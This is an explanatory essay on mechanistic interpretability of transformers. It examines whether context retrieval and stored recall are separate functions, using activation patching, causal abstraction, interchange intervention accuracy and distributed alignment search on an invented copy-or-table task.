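# Causal abstraction and the tests for separate memory functions in a transformer

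## What does it mean to say that a transformer has two separate memory functions?

A transformer is a type of neural network, and nearly all current large language models are transformers. Given a piece of text, these models predict what comes next. Sometimes the answer is in the prompt, and the model only has to find and repeat it. This is context retrieval. At other times the answer is not in the prompt, and the model produces it from its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same from one prompt to the next. This is stored recall, which many papers call parametric recall.

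Researchers often also claim that one set of the model's parts does the context retrieval, a different set does the stored recall, and neither set serves the other's function. We call this claim a functional split. The evidence for it usually comes from damaging a part and seeing which answers go wrong, but several quite different arrangements inside the model would produce the same pattern of errors.

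### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For every token position in the text it holds one vector, a list of numbers. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned code for that token, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and one feed-forward block, or MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). None of these overwrites the vector. Each computes something and adds the result, so that after layer $\ell$ the vector at position $i$ is

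$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the sum of the heads' outputs and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the MLP block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it. At the last position the model converts the finished vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

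An attention head moves information between positions. For position $i$, it gives each position $j \le i$ a weight $\alpha_{ij}$, with the weights summing to one, and adds $\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$ to the residual stream at position $i$. The weights determine which positions the information comes from, and the matrix $W_{OV}$, which is fixed by training, determines what the head copies from them.

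An MLP block works on one position at a time and has no access to the others. It compares the vector there with a long list of learned patterns $k_u$ and adds a learned output $v_u$ for each pattern that matches:

$$m(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot k_u)\, v_u,$$

where $g$ is a simple non-linear function, often one that sets negative matches to zero. A "component", from here on, is a single attention head or a single MLP block.

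*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that the final logits are a sum of one term for each component and one for the original embedding, because everything enters the stream by addition. A late component's term depends on what earlier components added to the stream, so even the component with the largest term for an answer may only be passing on a result that earlier components computed.

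### Two ways of answering, and a task that separates them

The needle-in-a-haystack test is a standard test of context retrieval. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) insert a sentence into a long, unrelated text and ask the model a question that the sentence answers. For example, the sentence might say that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, and the question might ask what to do in San Francisco. They first check that the model cannot answer from what it already knows, so a correct answer must come from the prompt.

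*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of stored recall. Given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the model continues with "Apple", which the prompt doesn't mention.

Ordinary text rarely shows whether a model copied an answer from the prompt or recalled it from training. If a prompt contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and then asks for the capital of France, both routes lead to the same word. A task where the two routes give different answers helps to distinguish them. Suppose that training has taught a small model a table from letters to digits, in which K maps to 3 and M maps to 8. The prompt lists different pairs, K 7 and M 2, followed by a cue and a query letter. If the cue is "copy", the right answer is the token that followed the query letter earlier in the prompt. If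 the cue is "table", the right answer is the memorised digit. For the query K, that means 7 under the copy cue and 3 under the table cue. The rest of the discussion uses this invented task because it is small enough that we can say exactly what each component would have to do.

### Why heads go with context and MLP blocks with knowledge

Part of the reason is architectural and can be established without an experiment. Only attention heads move information between positions, so an answer that appears earlier in the prompt must pass through a head to reach the last position.

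Elhage and colleagues also found how a head can do this when they identified what they call induction heads in small two-layer transformers with no MLP blocks. In the running example, an early head at the position of the 7 would attend one step back and write into the stream the information that the preceding token was K. When K appeared again as the query, a later head would use that information to attend to the 7 and copy it to the output. The researchers tested their model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where learned statistics about which token follows which could not help, and the heads still attended to the right place.

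The first argument that MLP blocks store knowledge is that they hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) note in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. The paper interprets the formula for the MLP block as a memory in which each key $k_u$ detects a pattern in the text and each value $v_u$ favours certain next tokens. To test this, the researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns the passages shared. The students found at least one pattern for every key.

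The evidence on values is weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked next token matched the token that actually followed the passage that most strongly activated its key in at most about 3.5% of cases. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most single values still can't be read as a specific continuation.

That an MLP-like layer *can* hold a table such as K to 3 is beyond doubt, because one can write the table down. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) reproduces a construction by Bietti and colleagues that replaces the MLP block with a single matrix:

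$$W_F = \sum_{v}\sum_{u} \log \pi(u \mid v)\; w_U(u)\, w_E(v)^{\top}.$$

Here $\pi(u \mid v)$ is the probability that token $u$ follows token $v$, $w_E(v)$ is the embedding of $v$, and $w_U(u)$ is the output vector for $u$. Different tokens' embeddings are nearly at right angles, so multiplying the matrix by the embedding of K cancels every entry except those for K and leaves a list of K's successors, each weighted by its log-probability.

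In one small model, training did put the table in an MLP block. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, trained a two-layer transformer on a task close to the running example. Half the time, the token after a certain trigger was a target that varied from sequence to sequence, so the model had to find it in the context. The other half, it was a fixed "noise" token that the model could memorise. The trained model correctly gave the noise token a probability of about one half. When the researchers removed the second layer's MLP block, the probability of the context-dependent target rose to about 0.98, which showed that the memorised association had been in that block and that copying from the context did not depend on it.

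This result is very clean, but it concerns associations that depend only on the last token. Chen and colleagues class the recall of facts as reasoning over the context, because the model must combine a subject with a relation. The separation is less clean for facts. In 2023, Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open language models. They found that early MLP blocks encode words related to the subject ("Beats Music") at the subject's position. Information about the relation ("is owned by") then moves to the last position, where attention heads in the upper layers extract the matching attribute. They saw this extraction in about 70% of predictions, and the heads often held subject-to-attribute mappings in their own weights. Recalling stored facts therefore involves attention heads too, and some of those facts may be stored in them.

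Model families may also differ. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the importance of early MLP blocks in GPT and LLaMA models but found that early attention mattered more in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, still lists storage in MLP blocks and in attention as competing hypotheses. "Heads for context, MLP blocks for knowledge" is therefore only a reasonable first guess.

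### Removing and replacing a component's output

To find out what a component contributes, experimenters change its output while the model runs and see how this affects the model's answer. Ablation means removing a component's contribution. Later layers still need a vector as input, so the experimenter has to replace the component's output with another vector. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, which keeps whatever is common to all of them. Resample ablation uses the component's output on one other input.

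Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and Ferrando and colleagues warn that setting activations to zero can push a model into states that never arise in normal use. A wrong answer may then be caused by the unusual state rather than the missing information.

Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another. Activation patching, also called interchange intervention, is the basis of a formal test of which algorithm a network runs. Patching works in two directions. In the example, the working run has the pair K 7, the copy cue and the answer 7, and a second run differs only in having the pair K 5.

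- Corrupting the working run: copy a component's output from the K 5 run into the K 7 run. If the model stops answering 7, that output was *necessary* to the behaviour.
- Restoring the corrupted run: copy the output from the K 7 run into the K 5 run. If the answer changes from 5 to 7, that output was *sufficient* to bring the behaviour back.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other, and logic gates show why. If an answer requires two components together, they act as an AND gate. Corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring one alone achieves nothing while the other remains corrupted. If either component is enough, they act as an OR gate. Restoring one alone then works, but corrupting one alone does no harm, so an experimenter who only corrupts components one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

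In the Qwen-based models, Choe and colleagues found that restoring early attention brought back factual answers, but cutting the same layers out of a restored run barely affected those answers. They concluded that the cut had been too weak and instead zeroed each module's output over five consecutive layers, which did show a contribution from attention. These observations would also fit if the layers can stand in for one another.

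Tests of sufficiency can also mislead. Restoring a component in a late layer can bring back the whole behaviour even if that component does only the last step, because it has already received everything that earlier layers computed. For such reasons, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a circuit (a group of connected components proposed as the source of a behaviour) as well supported only when several kinds of intervention agree on both the original and held-out examples.

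Patching also reveals only what differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patch in states from "The Louvre is in", and one finds the components that deal with the landmark; patch in states from an Italian version, and one finds those that register the language. In the running example there are three things to vary:

| What changes between the runs | Answer under the copy cue | Answer under the table cue |
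|---|---|---|
| The pair, from K 7 to K 5 | 7 becomes 5 | 3 stays 3 |
| The query, from K to M | 7 becomes 2 | 3 becomes 8 |
| The cue, to the other cue | 7 becomes 3 | 3 becomes 7 |

Changing the pair in the prompt isolates context retrieval, but no change to the prompt isolates stored recall in the same way. The table is in the weights, so the only way to get a different entry is to query a different letter, which also changes the copied answer. A component that responds to a changed query under both cues might hold the table, or it might only pass on which letter was queried.

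### Location and function

All of these methods identify which components an answer depends on, but a functional split is a claim about the operations that the components carry out. Two separate sets of components can carry out the same operation, and a single set can carry out two different ones.

One location can hold two functions. When Chen and colleagues trained a version of their model without MLP blocks, the memorised association and the copying ended up in the same attention value matrix but in different subspaces, meaning along different directions of the vectors. When the noise was rare enough, they could trim away the memorised part and keep the copying. A list of important components would have included this matrix as a single item, even though it held both functions.

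Two locations can also share one function. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" heads. When an experimenter removes a head that copies a name into the answer, a previously idle head starts to copy the name instead. They cite a measurement in which such compensation offset about 70% of the loss.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that in a sense we already know every low-level causal fact about a network, since we have all its weights, but we lack an account at the level of the algorithm.

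### Four hypotheses about the same two sets

Suppose experiments have tied a set of components A to context retrieval and a set B to stored recall. At least four arrangements could produce this finding.

**Separate functions.** A does all of the copying and B does all of the table lookup. In the example, A contains the two heads of the induction mechanism, which find the earlier K and bring the 7 to the final position. B is an MLP block that turns the query K into a 3. The cue must also determine which answer the model gives, and since the cue sits at a different position from the query, only a head can move that information to the query's position. In the strictest version, that head belongs to A. A then adds 7 strongly enough to outweigh the 3 under the copy cue and adds nothing under the table cue, while B writes its 3 on every run. Without A, the model would answer 3 under both cues,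 and without B it would still copy perfectly.

**Separate functions with shared parts.** On this hypothesis, a single head reads the cue for both lookups, and a late MLP block may turn either result into a clear output. Different components still find the 7 in the prompt and the 3 in the weights, using different operations. Damage to a shared part ruins both kinds of answer, so that result is not evidence against separate functions. Because all components read from and write to the same stream, a trained model with no shared parts would be rather surprising.

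**One mechanism can be reached by different routes.** Suppose that an MLP block writes the table's entry, 3, into the stream at the position of the first K, next to the position that holds the 7. A later head then fetches a digit from one of those two positions, and the cue determines only which one. The head uses the same operation and the same weights in both cases. A (the head that marks the 7 as K's successor) and B (the MLP block that supplies the 3) only prepare what the later head needs. Removing A would break only copying, and removing B would break only table answers, so an experimenter would see what looks like two memory systems even though a single mechanism does the retrieving. This is plausible because the heads that Geva and colleagues found fetching "Apple" also bring an answer forward from an earlier position, though this does not establish that the same heads copy from the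 prompt.

This differs from two functions with shared parts in whether the shared step is the retrieval itself or only supports it. Which step should be called memory is debatable.

**Roles that change with the input.** A head might copy the 7 when the query is K and help to deliver the memorised 8 when the query is M, while another head does the opposite. The members of A and B would then vary from prompt to prompt. Wu and colleagues found a milder kind of variation in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, where 12 copying heads were active in every context they tried and weaker ones were active only for certain tokens and contexts. Those weaker heads turn on and off, which is a smaller change than switching from one job to another. If heads did switch jobs, an experimenter who averaged over many prompts could still get two separate lists, as long as each head did one job more often than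 the other.

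## What does causal abstraction require before a network counts as running an algorithm?

All four arrangements give the right answer on every prompt and can yield the same two lists of important components. They differ in what should happen when an experimenter changes one internal state and lets the rest of the computation continue. To test for this difference using causal abstraction, a researcher writes the proposed algorithm as a small causal model, states which parts of the network correspond to each of the model's variables, and checks whether the network and the model respond in the same way to the same change.

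### Algorithms as causal models

The definitions here come from the 2025 *Journal of Machine Learning Research* version of *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues. A causal model has variables, a range of possible values for each, and a mechanism for each. The mechanism of a variable $X$ is a function $F_X$ that computes $X$ from the values of other variables. Once the inputs are set, applying the mechanisms in order gives every variable a value. This full set of values is the model's solution, $\mathrm{Solve}(M)$.

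A transformer fits the definition of a causal model. Its variables are its activations, and its mechanisms are the computations of its heads and MLP blocks. A short program also fits the definition, so a researcher can describe both in the same terms.

A hard intervention sets one or more variables to chosen values by replacing their mechanisms with constants. It leaves every other mechanism intact, so the change spreads through the rest of the model as usual.

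In the copy-or-table task, for example, $c(q)$ is the digit that follows the letter $q$ in the prompt, and $t(q)$ is the digit that the memorised table gives for $q$. With the pairs K 7 and M 2 in the prompt, $c(\text{K})$ is 7 and $t(\text{K})$ is 3. The inputs are the pairs, the query letter $Q$ and the cue $U$, and the output is $Y$.

The first candidate algorithm, which we can call the switch model, has one variable for the retrieved answer and one for the stored answer:

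$$R = c(Q), \qquad S = t(Q), \qquad Y = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } U = \text{copy} \\ S & \text{if } U = \text{table.} \end{cases}$$

It does both lookups on every run, and the cue only decides which result becomes the output. The second candidate, the one-answer model, has a single intermediate variable:

$$Z = \begin{cases} c(Q) & \text{if } U = \text{copy} \\ t(Q) & \text{if } U = \text{table,} \end{cases} \qquad Y = Z.$$

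The two models give the same output on every prompt, but a hard intervention can distinguish them. Suppose the cue is "table" and the query is K, so that both models answer 3. Setting $R$ to 5 in the switch model leaves the answer at 3, because the switch passes on $S$. Setting $Z$ to 5 in the one-answer model changes the answer to 5.

### When a small model describes a large one

Comparing a variable that holds a single digit with a vector of several thousand numbers requires a translation. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein and colleagues, 2017) introduced a general form of this translation, called an exact transformation. A map $\tau$ turns complete states of the detailed model into complete states of the simple one, and a map $\omega$ turns interventions on the detailed model into interventions on the simple one. The transformation is exact if intervening on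 the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the simple model. The paper gave no rule for choosing among the exact transformations that a system might allow.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argued that this definition is too permissive. A researcher who can choose $\omega$ separately from $\tau$ can hide real differences between the interventions that the two models allow. They therefore proposed a series of stricter definitions, ending with constructive abstraction, in which every high-level variable summarises its own group of low-level variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) still treats constructive abstraction as the central notion in the field.

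Not every way of grouping variables works. Beckers and Halpern point out that one cannot replace three variables with their sum if two settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. They also describe a model of 99 voters whose simple version keeps only the totals for three groups of 33. An intervention on one voter has no clear counterpart in that version.

In the form that Geiger and colleagues use, the researcher first gives an alignment map, which divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping cells, with one cell $\Pi_X$ for each high-level variable $X$ and a leftover cell for everything the simple model ignores. The map also includes a function $\pi_X$ for each $X$, which converts the values in its cell into a value of $X$. For $R$, the cell might be the output of one copying head at the last position, and $\pi_R$ would map each output vector to the number it represents,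 such as 7 or 5. Together these functions determine both $\tau$ and $\omega$, so the researcher can no longer choose $\omega$ freely.

The small model $H$ is a constructive abstraction of the network $L$ under this alignment if

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ that sets whole cells to values the alignment can interpret. Here $L_i$ is the network after the intervention, and $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the small model after the corresponding one. If $i$ gives the copying head the vector that means 5, then $\omega(i)$ sets $R$ to 5. The equation requires the two models to agree afterwards on $R$, on $S$ and on the answer.

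Geiger and colleagues prove that every such alignment breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. An abstraction can therefore leave out much detail, as long as what remains has the right causes and effects.

The rule against overlapping cells connects causal abstraction to a functional split. If the switch model is a constructive abstraction of a transformer, then one set of activations stands for $R$, another stands for $S$, and no activation belongs to both. This is close to the claim that different parts do the two jobs, but it is weaker because the leftover cell can contain machinery that both lookups depend on, such as an early block that prepares the query letter. Separate functions with shared parts can therefore satisfy it. It is also finer-grained, because the cells consist of activations rather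 than whole components. The activations for $R$ and $S$ could come from an MLP block and a head, two heads in one layer, or two halves of a single head's output.

### One interchange intervention, step by step

In practice nobody knows in advance which vectors mean 5. An interchange intervention avoids the problem by taking the vector from a run in which the variable should have that value. Suppose the hypothesis is that the output of a particular head at the last position stands for $R$ in the switch model. One test of it goes like this:

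1. Choose a base input: the pairs K 7 and M 2, the copy cue and the query K. The correct answer is 7.
2. Choose a source input that differs only in the pair K 5. The correct answer is 5.
3. Run the network on the source and save the head's output. Run the switch model on the source and save the value of $R$, which is 5.
4. Run the network on the base, but substitute the saved vector for the head's own output. The later layers then compute as usual.
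5. Run the switch model on the base with $R$ fixed at 5. It gives the answer 5.
6. Compare the network's answer with that prediction. If the network also answers 5, the intervention counts as a match.

The procedure defines $\pi_R$ only implicitly, by mapping the vector the head produces on each input to the value of $R$ on that input. If the head produces the same vector on two inputs with different values of $R$, no such function exists and the abstraction fails.

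Interventions are most informative when the algorithm predicts an answer that neither run gave. Geiger and colleagues work through an example on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm computes whether each pair matches, stores the results in two variables, and compares them. In a small network that they built by hand to follow this algorithm, four of the eight units in the first hidden layer represent the first variable and the other four represent the second. Only the first pair matches in the base input, and only the second matches in the source input, so the network answers "false" to both. Copying the values of the second four units from the source run into the base run makes the network answer "true", because its units now represent two matching pairs. If the patch had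 only carried over the source run's answer, the network would have answered "false".

### Grading a partial match

The matching condition either holds or fails, and trained networks rarely satisfy it perfectly. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of interventions that give a match:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathrm{out}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i))\big) = \mathrm{out}\big(\mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})\big)\,\big]\Big].$$

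Here $P$ is the distribution from which the experimenter draws interventions, "out" selects the output variable, and the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If 870 of 1,000 sampled interventions match, the IIA is 87%. If the base and the source are always the same input, the patch changes nothing and the IIA is the rate at which the network and the algorithm give the same answers.

IIA is one case of approximate abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues define with three choices: a measure of how similar two high-level states are, a distribution over interventions, and a statistic that reduces the similarity scores to one number. For IIA, the measure is whether the outputs are identical, and the statistic is the average. Other studies use the difference between two logits or a distance between probability distributions. A researcher can also set a cutoff and accept the algorithm if the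 score exceeds it.

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) grades an abstraction by its largest discrepancy over all interventions rather than the average. An algorithm that fails on one intervention in a thousand has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 99.9%, but by the worst-case standard it may be as bad as one that always fails. The paper also proves that, under a consistency condition, a constructive approximate abstraction is an exact abstraction of some other low-level model similar to the real one, so a network with a high score closely resembles one that runs the algorithm exactly.

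IIA is also a weaker test than the matching condition, because it compares only outputs. Even an IIA of 100% therefore does not guarantee a valid abstraction when the algorithm has several intermediate variables, as Erik and his co-authors note in a comparison of several such tests on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site.

### What the rival models predict

In another case, the two memory functions compete. The base run has the pairs K 7 and M 2, the table cue and the query K, so its answer is 3. The source run has the pair K 5, the copy cue and the same query, so its answer is 5. An experimenter copies a set of states from the source run into the base run. The answer stays 3 if those states hold $R$ of the switch model, and becomes 5 if they hold $Z$ of the one-answer model.

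An answer of 3 would be good evidence against the one-answer model, provided that the same states do change the answer when the base run has the copy cue. Otherwise the states might simply have no effect on anything. An answer of 5 is harder to interpret, because the cue might act before retrieval instead of after it. In that case the copying heads would work only when the cue calls for them:

$$R = \begin{cases} c(Q) & \text{if } U = \text{copy} \\ \text{empty} & \text{if } U = \text{table,} \end{cases} \qquad S = t(Q), \qquad Y = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } R \text{ is not empty} \\ S & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

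This early-cue model is the strictest version of separate functions. Patching $R$ from the context run puts a 5 where the base run had nothing. The 5 then outweighs the stored 3, and the answer becomes 5, as in the one-answer model. A context state can therefore override a stored answer even when the two lookups are fully separate.

A second patch distinguishes all three models. Both runs now have the pairs K 7 and M 2. The base run has the copy cue and the query K, and its answer is 7. The source run has the table cue and the query M, and its answer is 8.

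| What the patched states hold | Context run (K 5) patched into the table run for K | Table run for M patched into the copy run for K |
|---|---|---|
| $R$ in the switch model | 3 | 2 |
| $S$ in the switch model | 3 | 7 |
| $R$ in the early-cue model | 5 | 3 |
| $Z$ in the one-answer model | 5 | 8 |
| $R$, $S$ and the cue together in the switch model | 5 | 8 |

In the switch model, the source run looked up the 2 that follows M even though its cue selected the table. Patching that 2 into a run with the copy cue makes it the answer. In the early-cue model, the source run retrieved nothing, so the patch empties $R$ and the base run uses its own stored answer, 3, instead. In the one-answer model, the source run's 8 replaces the 7.

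The last row of the table shows a practical risk. If the experimenter patches the whole residual stream at the last position after both lookups have finished, the patch can carry both answers and the cue. The switch model then makes the same predictions as the one-answer model. Every network that solves the task also has its final answer in a single vector just before the output, so some late state will always behave like $Z$. Finding such a state is no evidence against a split. To get evidence, the experimenter has to test whether any earlier and smaller sets of states behave like $R$ and $S$.

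The arrangement with one mechanism and two routes would also show up here. The output of the head that fetches both kinds of answer behaves like $Z$ in both patches. The MLP block has its own stored answer, but on runs with the table cue, no state holds the answer from the prompt because the head never fetches it.

### Two variables in the same heads

So far each cell has been a set of individual activations. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can lead to a false negative. Their example is a tiny network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs "true" only when both are 1. It has two hidden units:

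$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ,$$

and it answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is above zero. The natural algorithm stores the first input in one variable, stores the second in another, and checks that both are true.

Suppose $h_1$ stands for the first variable. The hidden units are about −0.34 and 0.94 for the base input (0, 1), and about 0.60 and 1.28 for the source input (1, 1). If we replace the algorithm's first variable with its value from the source, both variables are true and the algorithm outputs "true". Replacing $h_1$ in the same way gives the network 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false", so the network fails the test even though it solves the task perfectly.

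The failure comes from the choice of coordinates. Each hidden unit mixes the two inputs because the weights rotate the input vector by 20 degrees. Rotating the hidden vector back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates that equal $x_1$ and $x_2$. In these coordinates, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), which converts back to hidden unit values of 0.60 and 1.28. The network now computes 0.08 and answers "true", as the algorithm requires.

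Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for such a rotation automatically. Let $h$ be the vector of activations under study, which may join the outputs of several heads, and let $\Theta$ be a rotation matrix. Let $D$ be a matrix that keeps the rotated coordinates assigned to one variable and sets the others to zero. The intervention replaces the base vector with

$$h' = \Theta^{\top}\big[(I - D)\,\Theta h_{\text{base}} + D\,\Theta h_{\text{source}}\big].$$

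The intervention rotates the base and source vectors, replaces the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates the result back. For each pair of inputs, the causal model gives the answer the network should produce after the intervention. Gradient descent then adjusts $\Theta$, but not the network's weights, to make the network produce that answer as often as possible.

In the original DAS, the researcher chooses how many coordinates each variable gets. *Boundless* DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns this number, by gradually sharpening a mask over the rotated coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the result as a division of the vector into perpendicular subspaces, one for each variable, with a remainder for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour.

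When Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network on hierarchical equality, DAS found a rotation under which the two-variable algorithm had an IIA of 100%. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) report in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the earlier work, which searched over individual units without a rotation, had found no constructive abstraction of the trained network, because information about the two pairs was spread over the same units.

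$R$ and $S$ can therefore have disjoint cells and still lie in the same heads. For example, one head's output might carry the retrieved digit along one direction and the stored digit along a perpendicular one, with both directions spread over all the activations. The head belongs to both variables in the original coordinates, but each variable has its own cell in the rotated coordinates, and the switch model can be a good abstraction of the network. Removing the head would still destroy both kinds of answer. The switch model would describe the algorithm correctly even though the two functions are not split between two sets of components.

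A researcher who reports that two variables are separate has to report the coordinates in which they are separate. Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations, such as all rotations or all invertible functions. Most work on language models uses only linear translations. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear one, though small recurrent networks do contain clearly non-linear representations. Restricting the class is important because, without limits, nearly any network would count as running nearly any algorithm under mild conditions.

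Even a linear subspace with a perfect score may hold something other than the variable it is named for. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed in only one word. DAS found a subspace that scored 100% as a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". Further analysis showed that the subspace held the identities of the two words, which the model had yet to compare. Similarly, a subspace that seems to hold the stored digit 8 might hold only the letter M, which the model has yet to look up in the table. If that state also feeds the copying heads, patching it will change answers under the copy cue too, so a test with both cues will reveal the mistake.

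### Why one accurate variable does not show separateness

An experimenter looking for retrieval from context will naturally test $R$ on prompts that call for it. On these prompts, all three models predict that the source's digit will replace the base's digit, so a network with a single answer variable will pass with an IIA of 100%. The experimenter can then test $S$ on prompts with the table cue and get 100% again from the same states, even though the network has only one answer variable.

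Mixing the cues makes the test far more informative. Suppose an experimenter tests the switch model's $R$ on three networks, each of which runs one of the three algorithms exactly. In each network the experimenter patches $R$, or $Z$ in the one-answer network. Suppose also that the base and source always have different query letters, and that all the digits involved are different.

| Cue in the base, then in the source | Network with a late switch | Network with an early cue | Network with one answer variable |
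|---|---|---|---|
| copy, copy | match | match | match |
| copy, table | match | miss | miss |
| table, copy | match | miss | miss |
| table, table | match | match | miss |
| **IIA if all four are equally common** | **100%** | **50%** | **25%** |

A low IIA does not rule out separate functions either. The early-cue network does the two lookups in different places, but it scores only 50% because the test assumes the wrong place for the cue. Each score applies to a complete algorithm together with an alignment, so an experimenter has to try the early-cue model before concluding that the functions are not separate.

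Even a score of 100% with mixed cues supports only an algorithm with one intermediate variable, $R$, in which the table lookup is part of whatever produces the output. The test shows that the patched states carry the retrieved answer and do not change stored answers. It does not show whether the stored answer has its own variable, which components compute it, or whether those components also help produce $R$. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) accordingly defines IIA for each variable and requires a perfect score for all of them.

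Testing the variables one at a time is not enough. Erik and his co-authors give an example with five nodes that all do the same computation, where the majority decides the output. Because the five always agree, changing any one of them has no effect. A false account that gives the nodes different jobs can therefore pass every test that intervenes on a single node, and it fails only when the experimenter changes several at once. Research on memory risks the same error, because the false account claims that identical parts have distinct functions.

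Geiger and colleagues therefore also checked their hand-built network with joint interventions. The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 combinations of a base and a source for each variable, and 531,441 combinations of a base with a separate source for each of the two variables. The network matched the algorithm on all of them. A language model has far too many possible inputs to check every combination, so experimenters have to sample.

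For the switch model, a joint test takes $R$ from one source and $S$ from another. Suppose the base has the query K, the source for $R$ contains the pair K 5, and the source for $S$ has the query M. The network should then answer 5 if the base has the copy cue and 8 if it has the table cue. The base run alone would have given 7 and 3, respectively. A network whose only intermediate variable is $Z$ has no two disjoint sets of states that could produce both results.

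## Can a network pass an interchange test for an algorithm it does not run?

A network can pass even the joint test for $R$ and $S$ without running the switch model if the researcher can choose any alignment map. Restricting the map removes the worst cases, but false passes are still possible with an ordinary rotation, or even with no rotation.

### A map that does the algorithm's work

Distributed alignment search looks for a rotation of a layer's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible re-coding of the activations, however irregular. They proved that for any network that solves a task, and any algorithm that solves the same task, some map makes every interchange intervention a match, joint interventions included. The proof needs five assumptions:

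- One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text.
- No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations. The paper proves that a transformer with random weights has this property with probability one, if we ignore rounding.
- At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation vector would make the remaining layers give that answer.
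- The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable gets a unit of its own, the order of the layers respects the order of the algorithm's steps, and every layer has a unit to spare.
- The network solves the task.

The copy-or-table task shows how the proof works. Suppose a network runs the one-answer model, and a researcher wants it to pass as the switch model. The researcher assigns $R$ and $S$ to one re-coded coordinate each, in the same layer, and builds the map like this:

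1. Re-code the activations for each prompt so that every single coordinate identifies the whole prompt. There are more than enough real numbers to give each prompt its own value.
2. Define $R$ as whatever $c(Q)$ is for the prompt that the first coordinate identifies, and $S$ as whatever $t(Q)$ is for the prompt that the second identifies.
3. Take a base prompt with the pair K 7, the table cue and the query K, and a source prompt with the pair K 5. Copy the source's first coordinate into the base. The result is a mixture that no prompt produces, because its coordinates identify different prompts. They still contain everything needed to work out the switch model's answer, which is 3.
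4. Convert the mixture back into ordinary activations. No prompt has claimed an activation vector for this mixture, so the researcher can pick one. Pick any unused vector that the later layers turn into a 3.

A free vector always exists. If one vector makes the network answer 3 by some margin, so does every vector close enough to it. There are uncountably many of those, and the prompts and mixtures use at most countably many. The full proof repeats the construction at each layer that holds a variable.

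The later layers only need to be able to output a 3 from *some* vector, because the map supplies that vector. The same method would also make the network pass the test for the one-answer model, or for a model with three memories. A perfect IIA under an unrestricted map is therefore no evidence for two memory variables, and researchers have to choose the class of permitted maps before they look at the scores.

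### Untrained networks that pass

The theorem establishes only that a suitable map exists. A researcher might never find it from a limited number of examples, and Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. They therefore also tried to learn such maps, using a reversible residual network (RevNet) instead of a rotation. A RevNet is a neural network that can also compute its input from its output.

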